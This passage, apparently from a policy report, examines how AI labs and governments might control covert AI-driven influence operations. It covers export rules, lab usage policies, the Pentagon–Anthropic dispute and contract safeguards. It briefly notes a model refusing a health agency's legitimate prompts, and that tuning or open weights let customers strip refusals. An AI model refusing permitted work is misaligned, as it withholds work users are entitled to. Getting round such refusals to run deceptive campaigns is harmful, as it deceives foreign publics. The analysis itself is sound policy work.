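Spyware companies also sell a specialised product to a small number of government buyers, so an export officer can review each sale. A general-purpose model has millions of users, and a regulator who treated every account as a potential weapon sale would get a great many false alarms, as a lab does when it screens all its customers. The comparison with spyware works better for dedicated products such as BBS's election platform, which few buyers would want for honest reasons.

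### What governments could add

The main argument for new controls is that a customer refused by one lab often goes to another, while a law binds every supplier in the country. A law also keeps a lab that refuses a customer from losing the contract to a less careful competitor, and governments can draw on intelligence that no lab has. Governments have four main ways to impose such controls.

Regulators could add persuasion tools to a control list, but they would have to define them. A definition based on measured persuasiveness would quickly fail, since Hackenburg and colleagues tuned even a model small enough to run on a laptop to be persuasive. Any threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover a large share of the world's open models. A definition based on function could work for software that runs many accounts while hiding that one operator controls them. It would not cover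 ordinary scheduling tools for brands, as long as the accounts state who owns them.

**An end-use control on covert influence** would require a licence when the supplier knows that a government will use the product to address another country's public under false identities. It addresses the complaint that "disinformation" is too vague, because officials would not have to judge whether a message is true. Britain's offence of foreign interference shows that a legislature can define misrepresentation of identity and purpose in a statute.

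An end-use control would do little if it covered only software exports, because most known operators used hosted accounts. It would have to cover services too, as the rule on military intelligence does. It would also depend on what the supplier knows. A lab would have nothing to report if it saw only translation requests, but it would have something to report if it read the campaign plan, as OpenAI did in the Takaichi case.

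**Governments can already list named firms.** The Treasury listed the Center for Geopolitical Expertise on the evidence of its conduct, without having to define a persuasion tool. Labs can also check a customer's name far more easily than its purpose. But listing is slow, a firm can reopen under another name, and politics affects which firms are listed, as it did with DeepSeek. Firms may also fight exposure. Appin, an Indian company that Reuters described as a hacking firm for hire, won a court order that made Reuters take down its investigation of the company for a time. In September 2026, US lawmakers were still asking the Commerce Department to list Appin, Techdirt reported.

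**The chip rules already include a duty to check customers.** Since January 2026, exporters seeking case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China have had to meet conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The November rule also requires data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership. For AI labs, a similar duty would make most sense for tuned models, private installations and high-volume political work. Applying it to every chat account would mean collecting identity documents from millions of people, and dissidents would have the most to fear from such a database.

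Of the four options, listing firms and adopting an end-use control that covers services seem the most promising. Together they would reach a company like BBS and a government like the Emirates, which existing rules largely miss, without restricting ordinary drafting and translation. Adding an item to the control list is worth trying only for software that runs fake accounts.

### The objections

Free speech law is the most serious obstacle in the United States. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Court upheld the labelling rules for foreign agents' films. The two cases suggest that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose a message's sponsor than a ban on the message. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked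 most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds.

An end-use control aimed at hidden sponsors is closer to the labelling rules than to the postal law. But it would still require a licence before anyone could produce political speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of such requirements. The legal risk would be lower if the control covered only suppliers who work for foreign governments, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. The lab does have those rights, however, and could argue that its own work is speech.

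Open weights limit every option, because a licence rule can't recall a model people have already downloaded. Governments could restrict publication itself, but a US appeals court ruled in 2000 that encryption source code is protected expression, and a developer would cite that case. Courts haven't settled whether the ruling applies to weights, which are long lists of numbers that nobody reads as text. A publication rule would also bind only the countries that adopted it, and most of the best open models now come from China.

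Suppliers would probably lose few sales if the controls stay narrow, because account-running software and covert campaigns for foreign states are a small market compared with ordinary office work. Uncertainty about what the controls cover would do more harm. A health ministry in a country with a poor reputation might wait months for a licence for a measles campaign, or labs might stop answering its emails because the legal advice costs more than the contract. A control should therefore exempt work that names its sponsor.

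The last objection is that governments will exempt themselves. The French foreign ministry stressed that the Pall Mall guidelines don't challenge uses that states consider legitimate for national security or defence. Martin also reports complaints that Britain and France want to limit other states' access to spyware while promoting their own spyware industries. Governments would probably exempt themselves from a control on persuasion tools too. SOCOM could keep buying software to answer its critics abroad, because a US export rule doesn't cover sales to the Pentagon.

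An exemption for allies would be just as damaging. If investigators are right to trace PRISONBREAK to Israel, a control that applied only to adversaries would not have covered its suppliers, including whoever made the model behind the fake video of Evin Prison. Such a control could still reduce harm, because Russia, China and Iran account for a large share of the known operations. But other governments would have little reason to help enforce it, and without their help a customer could buy from a supplier in a country without such a rule.

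## Deciding which uses to permit, including by one's own government

The law rules out some customers but leaves most decisions about covert persuasion to the lab. The lab's own government is often the hardest customer to decide about. US export rules don't restrict sales to the Pentagon, officials can argue that national security depends on the tool, and a lab that refuses can lose much more than one contract. A lab could adopt one of four rules.

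### Four possible rules

Under a **deception ban**, a lab would help any government it can legally serve to speak in its own name, but would not help any government pose as somebody else. The main argument for the ban is that readers who think a message from the US Army or the Kremlin comes from a neighbour can't take its real source into account, however good the cause. The lab also doesn't have to decide which governments deserve its help.

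Two researchers who commented in The Intercept on SOCOM's request for propaganda agents gave further reasons for such a ban, though neither was proposing a policy for labs. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejected the idea that these tools only serve to counter an adversary's, calling offensive and defensive uses "two sides of the same coin" because a buyer could use the tools exactly as the adversary does. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, said covert American campaigns have not worked well and can backfire when exposed. In 2022 researchers revealed that US Central Command had secretly run fake accounts that pushed bogus news articles. The accounts had received little attention, and the exposure embarrassed the Pentagon.

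Under an **allies-only rule**, a lab would serve its own government and friendly ones, and refuse their rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for this distinction between states. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He ruled out all propaganda aimed at a democracy's own citizens, but wanted democracies to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside. That phrase could include influence operations, but doesn't necessarily.

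William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that China and Russia already run large AI-enabled influence campaigns and that countering them probably requires AI on the same scale. A defender of the allies-only rule can add that courts, journalists and voters in a democracy can expose and stop a bad campaign, which few people in Moscow or Beijing could safely attempt. Refusing both China and Taiwan would also hurt Taiwan more, since China has capable models of its own and Taiwan relies more on foreign suppliers.

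Under a **lawful-use rule**, a lab would leave the choice of uses to the elected government. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The democratic argument for the rule is that voters can remove a president but not a lab's chief executive. The practical argument is that commanders can't stop to ask a supplier for permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

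The lawful-use rule, if applied to every state, would oblige a lab to serve GoLaxy's clients too, because Chinese law presumably allows their work. Its American defenders mean it for their own government, so in practice it resembles an allies-only rule, though the argument for it is different.

Under a **no-persuasion rule**, a lab would refuse to write or target political messages for any state. The best argument for it is that labs seldom learn whose name a text is published under, so a lab that permits honest persuasion will sometimes supply the dishonest kind. Image companies have come close to this rule. Midjourney forbids customers to make images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's June 2024 policy barred users from promoting any candidate, party or political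 position, and from lobbying. Its 2025 *Usage policy update* narrowed these bans to deceptive uses.

### What the companies' policies say

Most published policies combine a ban on some kinds of deception with separate arrangements for governments. The table gives the date of each version because companies often rewrite their policies.

| Company | Version | Deception and politics | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
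| Anthropic | November 2026 | Bans fake personas, fake outlets, hidden sponsors and tools for running them | Anthropic may adjust the limits by contract |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Bans deceit, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying and election interference | National security work needs OpenAI's approval |
| Google | December 2024 | Bans undisclosed impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes, when meant to deceive | Google may allow exceptions where public benefits outweigh harms |
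| Meta (Llama 4) | April 2025 | Bans disinformation, fake engagement and passing off output as human | Bans military use, but Meta exempts US security agencies and some allies |
| xAI | January 2025 | Mainly requires users to obey the law and avoid harm | xAI supplies the US military |

Anthropic's policy is the most detailed on influence operations. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

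However, Anthropic may agree to different limits with a government to suit that government's "public mission and legal authorities", if the company judges the contract and safeguards adequate. In an earlier notice on such exceptions, Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example and said that the ban on disinformation campaigns would remain. The current policy's paragraph on government contracts doesn't include that commitment, so readers can't tell from the policy whether any government has permission to run invented personas.

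There is good reason to allow some exceptions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A health agency asks about dangerous diseases for reasons that a model may not recognise, so adjusted limits can make sense, but it is much less clear why such an agency would need fake citizens.

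An allies-only rule can achieve little when a model's weights are open. In November 2024 Meta allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and it later extended this permission to several US allies. Even so, the Russian network CopyCop probably ran an altered Llama model on its own servers.

Voice companies restrict a narrower kind of deception. In early 2024, after someone used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting, ElevenLabs began blocking clones of leading candidates in the United States and Britain. It also bans voter suppression and deceptive impersonation of candidates and officials. These safeguards are better at stopping a fake concession speech than an anonymous narrator reading a state's false story.

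A lab can teach a model to recognise clear cases of political deception. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 300 harmful election requests and all 300 legitimate ones in a test. Requests like the measles post are harder to classify.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US government tested whether an AI lab could hold it to limits on using the lab's models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the company's military policy had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks by weapons that act without human control.

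The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department told Anthropic to remove all its limits and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". In a memo on 9 January 2026, Hegseth made a similar clause compulsory for the department's AI contracts and, according to Techdirt, told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints".

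The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the negotiations using both sides' emails and sworn statements. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

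On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke a law to compel it to provide its services without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

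Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed how widely the military already used Claude. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

**Influence operations were not one of the disputed uses.** The court's account names only surveillance and autonomous weapons, and PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no* also describes only two objections. The court did not list the restrictions that Anthropic agreed to drop. Anthropic may have dropped the ban on covert influence, or the military policy may never have contained it. Either way, Anthropic did not choose to lose the contract over covert propaganda abroad. That is more consistent with Amodei's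 essay than with a deception ban that applies to every state.

Anthropic also had few means of enforcing any limit. The military's version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model already in use. If the military agreed to a ban on fake personas, Anthropic would have to rely mainly on the courts to enforce it.

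OpenAI accepted different terms. It says its agreement lets the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Covert influence abroad is not on that list. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. This shows that the department accepted the companies' terms, but the contracts may contain unpublished limits.

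The Pentagon moved quickly to replace Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved off them and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of uses it objected to, but probably did not deprive the Pentagon of much capability for long.

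Two courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court also found that the department had no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its models, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

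On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. For now, a lab that refuses to permit a use its own government wants should expect to lose the contract, and may lose other federal work.

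### How the rules handle four hard cases

| Case | Deception ban | Allies-only rule | Lawful-use rule | No-persuasion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading enemy troops about an attack | Refuse, unless it exempts combatants | Supply allies | Supply | Refuse |
| Getting signed news past a censor | Supply | Supply allies | Supply | Refuse |
| Answering propaganda without a signature | Refuse | Supply allies | Supply | Refuse |
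| Attacking a rival's vaccine through fake accounts | Refuse | Supply, unless it also limits methods | Supply if officials lawfully authorise it | Refuse |

The entries assume that the customer is the lab's own government or an ally.

### Deceiving enemy troops

Andrew Lohn, a former US National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers expected an operation on the wrong day and from the wrong direction. The law of war likewise permits ruses, including misinformation, but it forbids killing or capturing enemies by pretending to have protected status, for example by posing as Red Cross staff.

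A deception ban can exempt such ruses and still serve its purpose, because soldiers expect the enemy to mislead them, while readers of local news do not expect a foreign army to have written it. The exemption should cover messages to combatants about military matters, sent through channels that mainly reach combatants. It would include a false radio order to an enemy unit but not PRISONBREAK's posts urging people in Tehran to walk to a bombed prison, even though they appeared during a war.

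This test would require splitting up SOCOM's request. SOCOM is interested in messages aimed at people who discredit American messaging, a group that includes journalists and researchers as well as soldiers. In 2019 a senior special operations official described influence as an integral part of irregular warfare, and a year later SOCOM's commander wanted AI to help understand how "the population is thinking". An exemption for battlefield tricks would cover only a small part of those ambitions.

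A lab may still refuse battlefield deception because it does not trust its model with military decisions. This concern about reliability would apply equally to a truthful message that gave away an army's position.

### Reaching people behind censorship

An exiled Iranian news service may need disguised web addresses to reach readers in Iran. The addresses hide the connection from the censor, but the service still tells readers who it is, so a ban on deceiving readers would allow this. A ban on all persuasion would probably deny help to such a service if a government funded it, which would mainly benefit the censor.

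The case is harder when a foreign government pays a dissident who would go to prison if the payment became known. The dissident is a real person with sincere views, but the audience doesn't know about the sponsor. Anthropic's published policy bans concealing the sponsorship of messages meant to influence the public and has no exception for danger to the author. A reasonable compromise is to let a real author use a pseudonym while the publication discloses its foreign funding. For example, a site could state that it receives money from the Dutch government, so that readers know about the interest behind an article without learning who wrote it.

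Radio Free Europe is some evidence that such work can survive disclosure. The station broadcast to communist Eastern Europe from 1950 with secret CIA funding, while telling Americans that it depended on private donations. After the CIA's role became public, Congress began funding the station openly in the early 1970s, and it kept broadcasting. This is only one case, and the station already had an established audience, so a new website might not survive the same disclosure.

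### Answering propaganda without a signature

Military writers distinguish white propaganda, which states its source, from grey, which omits it, and black, which names a false one. Marcellino argues for answering hostile campaigns on the same scale, but that doesn't determine which kind to use, since a government could generate thousands of signed replies.

The strongest argument for unsigned replies is that people who distrust the sender will ignore a signed one, even if it is accurate. An accurate, unsigned fact-check does less harm than the same text attributed to an invented local doctor. A lab that bans deception could treat unsigned messages more leniently, but only if the wording and setting don't suggest an independent author. That condition is hard to meet on social media, where an account without a stated owner looks like it belongs to an ordinary person.

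Governments can also respond openly, in their own name. In February 2022, the United States publicly accused Russia of planning to film a fake attack as a pretext for invading Ukraine. Officials took responsibility for the claim, so journalists could and did press them for evidence. Russia still invaded, but the warning reached newspapers worldwide without the use of fake personas.

### The Pentagon's campaign against a Chinese vaccine

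In 2024, Reuters revealed that the US military had secretly run a social media campaign during the COVID-19 pandemic to turn people in Asia against China's Sinovac vaccine. According to The Intercept's account of the investigation, the military feared the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to China. Posts called the vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization had described it as safe and effective.

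According to Reuters, the campaign began in 2020 in the Philippines and later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East. Reuters found at least 300 fake accounts on X that matched descriptions from former officials. Some posts told Muslims that the vaccine might contain pork gelatin. American diplomats objected, but Jonathan Braga, the general who commanded special operations in the Pacific, pressed for the campaign. The Biden White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in 2021, and the public learned about them in 2024.

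An allies-only rule would have allowed this campaign because the customer was the lab's own government, even though the target was the public of the Philippines, a US treaty ally. A lab could add Amodei's condition that democracies should not come to resemble their adversaries, but his red line on propaganda protects only a democracy's own citizens. To exclude this campaign, the rule would also have to protect foreign publics, which would bring it close to a ban on deception.

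The campaign is as much a problem for the lawful-use rule. Congress had authorised the military to conduct clandestine influence operations abroad, and a 2019 order by the defence secretary let commanders bypass the State Department. A legal challenge might have succeeded, but the normal safeguards did not stop the campaign from starting. Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that an elected administration eventually stopped it, but that took about a year, while people were deciding whether to get vaccinated.

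Nobody has shown how many Filipinos refused a vaccine because of these posts. Trust in vaccines there had already fallen after a dispute over a dengue vaccine, and many things affected uptake in 2021. The case is therefore better evidence of what a democratic government will attempt than of how much harm fake accounts can do.

A lab that bans deception would have had grounds to refuse if it had known what the text was for. But the campaign ran before ChatGPT existed, so a refusal would probably not have prevented it.

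### What should change a fair-minded person's view

The four cases favour a deception ban that applies to every state, with a narrow exemption for messages aimed at combatants. This rule allows signed health notices and news for censored audiences, and it would have given a lab clear grounds to refuse the vaccine campaign. A lab that adopts it should publish the category of any exception it makes for a government, even if it keeps the customer's name secret. Otherwise a contract with its own government could remove the rule where it matters most without the public knowing.

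This ban would be worth reconsidering if democracies' covert campaigns had protected people where openly attributed messages failed, and if exposure had done little damage to public trust. Declassified evaluations of past operations would help, if agencies also released those of failures. Central Command's network and the vaccine campaign support the ban, but journalists and researchers are more likely to uncover clumsy operations than successful ones.

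The case for the allies-only rule depends on how often friendly governments deceive foreign publics and how quickly their own institutions stop them. If inspectors or courts ended most such campaigns within weeks, there would be good reason to treat allies differently from other states. The size of the threat matters too, because Marcellino's argument assumes that hostile campaigns work well enough to require a response in kind. Takedown reports suggest that many of them reach almost nobody. Evidence that covert AI campaigns had changed votes in Taiwan or Moldova would strengthen the argument.

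Supporters of the lawful-use rule should ask whether anyone outside the military reviews covert campaigns before they start. They should also look for cases in which a supplier's limits interrupted an operation. An interruption during a rescue, for example, would be a strong argument against limits that a supplier can enforce remotely. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of interrupting an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned one use of Claude, but Amodei told the department the company had no objection to it.

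The case for refusing all government persuasion work depends on how often honest-looking requests end in covert use. Labs could estimate this if they were able to trace a sample of the texts their models wrote for governments to where they appeared. If nearly all carried the ministry's name, a total refusal would mainly harm vaccination campaigns and public notices. If a large share appeared under invented names, refusal would seem much more reasonable, especially for customers who won't say where they publish.

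## Choosing the form of access and its conditions, with three worked requests

A lab that bans deception has to check whether its customers comply, and how much it can see depends on where the model runs. The form of access also affects whether the lab can refuse one request while serving the rest, whether it can cut the customer off, and who controls any extra training.

### What the supplier keeps in each form

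| Form of supply | Sees requests | Can refuse a single request | Can stop the service | Controls tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat account | Yes | Yes | Same day | Yes |
| API | Yes, but not the product built on it | Yes | Same day | Yes |
| Tuned model on the lab's servers | Yes | Yes, though tuning can weaken refusals | Same day | Shared: the customer supplies examples, the lab can reject them |
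| Government cloud | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Usually |
| Installation on the customer's machines | No | Only through refusals trained into the model | Only by withholding updates and support | Barely |
| Published weights | No | Only until somebody removes the refusals | No | No |

Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with an installed copy of the model. The copy refuses some requests at first, but the customer can rephrase them or train the copy further. Withholding updates penalizes the customer slowly, because the software still works and only gradually becomes outdated.

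A government cloud consists of servers that a technology company runs for government work, often secret work. The lab may be unable to see anything that happens there, even though the arrangement sounds like hosted access.

### What labs have agreed with governments

Three labs have supplied the Pentagon on different terms. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or their risk scores. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety software, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers are involved in the work. Google also agreed to all lawful uses, but promised to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reported that the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful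 operational decisions. A filter that the customer can have loosened protects better against careless staff than against a deliberate campaign.

OpenAI's terms on covert influence also appear to have loosened. Its first Pentagon contract, worth $200 million, required every use to comply with OpenAI's usage policies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s Defense Department deal targets healthcare, data analysis, and cyber defense*. Those policies ban deceit and impersonation. The 2026 agreement sets no limit on covert influence abroad, so it presumably allows whatever the law allows at the time. By contrast, OpenAI says it tied the limits on surveillance and weapons to current law so that later changes in the law could not weaken them.

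Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Psychological operations units mostly belong to the armed services and SOCOM, so the exclusion of intelligence agencies probably doesn't cover them.

OpenAI's undated principles for national security partnerships extend the approach to other countries. The company expects to work with the United States and its allies, but does not treat an alliance as sufficient, and it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. The principles do not mention influence operations, so a covert campaign that a government had properly authorised might pass.

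American civilian agencies have moved towards narrower terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, proposed a contract clause that would have given the government an irrevocable licence for any lawful purpose and barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. The June draft dropped both provisions and limited the licence to the purposes defined in each contract, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

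OpenAI also adapts its models for other countries through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which includes a pilot for students in Estonia. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) rules out large-scale manipulation in every deployment. For its own consumer products, OpenAI also promises that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language and tone but will not change the balance of facts, and that the model will tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons or adds something.

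On the day OpenAI published those promises, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a tuned version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. G42's chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

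The promise about balanced facts covers consumer products, so it may not apply to a version for officials. Slanted summaries in a government office do limited harm. But if a ministry put the same chatbot on a public website, citizens would get the government's line from what looks like a neutral assistant. The lab can reduce that risk by approving the training examples and specifying where the customer may use the model.

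A lab that sets too many conditions may lose the customer to open-weight models. At a 2025 event with OpenAI, G42's chief technology officer suggested that countries could use open-source models for some government services when other options cost too much (Fortune, 2025).

### Conditions a contract can set

If a lab names the permitted uses, it can check whether the customer keeps to them. For instance, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes an exception for foreign intelligence analysis that covered identifying covert influence campaigns. Under that exception, an analyst could ask Claude to map a network of fake accounts but not to run one. This works less well for translation, because the lab can't tell from a translated text where the customer will publish it.

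A disclosure condition covers part of that gap. The contract can require the words "Published by the Ministry of Health" on every page and account profile, which anybody can check by opening the page. An AI label alone is not enough, because a chatbot could identify itself as an AI and still hide the ministry behind it. Anthropic requires public chatbots to tell people at the start of each session that they are talking to an AI, and it separately bans hidden sponsorship.

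Usage records show what the customer asked for, and audits compare those records with what the customer published. For high-risk work, OpenAI suggests audit logs, misuse classifiers and AI oversight tools, and wants government oversight officials to be able to check how its models are used. This is sensible for secret work but weaker for persuasion abroad, where the inspector works for the government running the campaign and the deceived readers have nobody to complain to. A security-cleared auditor approved by both the lab and the government would be better.

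Volume limits are easy to set on hosted access. A ministry that publishes 30 notices a month in five languages needs 150 finished texts, so a cap of 1,000 leaves plenty of room for drafts and still stops a campaign of 5,000 posts. A cap does little to limit a customer with one influential outlet, such as the radio station in Bangui.

A ban on resale stops a ministry from lending its access to a contractor the lab has never checked. The contract should list every contractor with access, and the lab should check each addition as it would a new customer.

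### What provenance marks can prove

A provenance mark records where a piece of media came from. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a signed record to the file. A watermark instead makes small changes to the image, sound or text that people rarely notice but software can detect.

Signed records are hard to forge, but a user can delete the record before posting, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains. Social media platforms also routinely strip such data on upload, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). A missing record therefore proves little unless almost all content, including genuine footage, carries one.

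Watermarks last longer in images and video than in text, though determined operators can still remove them. By May 2026 Google's watermark, SynthID, had marked more than 100 billion items, and Google was extending it to OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs, according to *Dream machine* (2026). In text, paraphrasing can destroy the mark, and SynthID needs a long passage to work. It is therefore unlikely to expose an operator who runs a tweet through a second model.

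Even a mark that survives can only show that an AI made the newsreader's face, not who wrote the script. Marks may be more useful to the lab, which could look for its own watermark on accounts the customer never declared.

The EU's labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). A voluntary code explains how to comply, and Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

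### Suspension: Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft suspended services to a state customer in 2025, over surveillance rather than persuasion. On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israel's military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands by July. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but in May the company had said that, as far as it knew, it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

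Microsoft's president announced on 25 September that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Its investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, not the customer's content. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

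Microsoft had a rule but depended on leaks to learn that a customer might be breaking it. A lab can avoid relying on leaks by reserving the right to review how customers use its product. OpenAI, for example, sells to US agencies on terms that let it use their content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse.

The suspension covered only some services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the ministry remains a customer for others, including AI translation. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter in which rights groups urged Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israel's military and government.

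It probably did the unit little harm, too. Military officials told Israeli media that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no capability, although they had an incentive to say so. According to Microsoft, press reports at the time suggested the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. A customer using AI for persuasion could move even faster, because its prompts and persona lists take up almost no space.

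Microsoft has since begun strengthening its reviews of national security contracts before it signs them, when a supplier has the most bargaining power. Earlier, after the Hamas attack of October 2023, it gave Israel limited emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others. A supplier can therefore judge a military's requests one by one, at least on a small scale.

Governments have reason to dislike suspension clauses. Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private suppliers if companies cut them off often. The judges who upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon supply chains in September 2026 cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A lab can ease this worry by listing in the contract which breaches end the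 service at once and which allow time to fix the problem.

### Three invented requests

The three customers below and their figures are invented. The table applies the earlier calculations of effect and substitution to six months of each campaign. For posts and articles, it assumes that one view in 1,000 changes a mind and that extra messages reach new readers. Because the same people watch the bulletins every day, it assumes instead that 2% of regular viewers change their minds about something the government cares about. As before, p is the chance of a replacement, q is its usefulness and d is the share of the campaign lost in switching.

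| Six months | Defence ministry's posts | Agency's articles | Culture ministry's bulletins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with the model | 30,000 | 50,400 | 1,080 |
| Output without it | 6,000 | 8,640 | 0 |
| Audience | 30 readers per post | 10 readers per article | 60,000 regular viewers |
| Minds changed with the model | 900 | 504 | 1,200 |
| Added effect | 720 | 418 | 1,200 |
| p, q, d | 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0.95, 0.04 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 |
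| Changes a refusal prevents | 166 | 37 | 1,080 |

A refusal would have the most effect on the culture ministry, which has the most defensible request, and almost none on the agency. The figures therefore show how much the lab's choice matters, but not which choice is right. They also suggest spending the most time on requests from customers who have no alternative, because wrongly refusing them does the most damage.

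### The allied defence ministry

An allied defence ministry asks an American lab for 2,000 simulated readers, modelled on the public of a third country, so that it can test 40 draft messages a month. It also asks for 5,000 posts a month for accounts that look like those of local people. All the messages are accurate warnings about a hostile state's troop movements.

The ministry signs the contract itself and names its contractor, so the lab knows whom it would serve. Neither US sanctions nor export rules bar hosted access for this customer. The third country's law might be an obstacle, because posts that misrepresent who is speaking could be criminal there if that country has an offence like Britain's.

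A ban on deception rules out the posts even though they are true, because readers would think their neighbours wrote them, not a foreign ministry. The exemption for combatants doesn't apply, since the posts address the general public. A rule that limited access to allies or to lawful uses would allow them. The ministry could probably get the posts elsewhere, but a lab that would refuse this work if it were the only supplier shouldn't accept it just because there are others.

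The simulated readers are harder to judge, because a ministry can use them to improve signed statements. Their responses don't prove how people will react. If the ministry tests two versions on 400 real people each, chance alone can produce a gap of about seven percentage points, which falls to about three with 2,000 each. Adding simulated readers also narrows the margin, but only around the model's guess about how the public will react. The ministry should therefore test its best drafts on real people.

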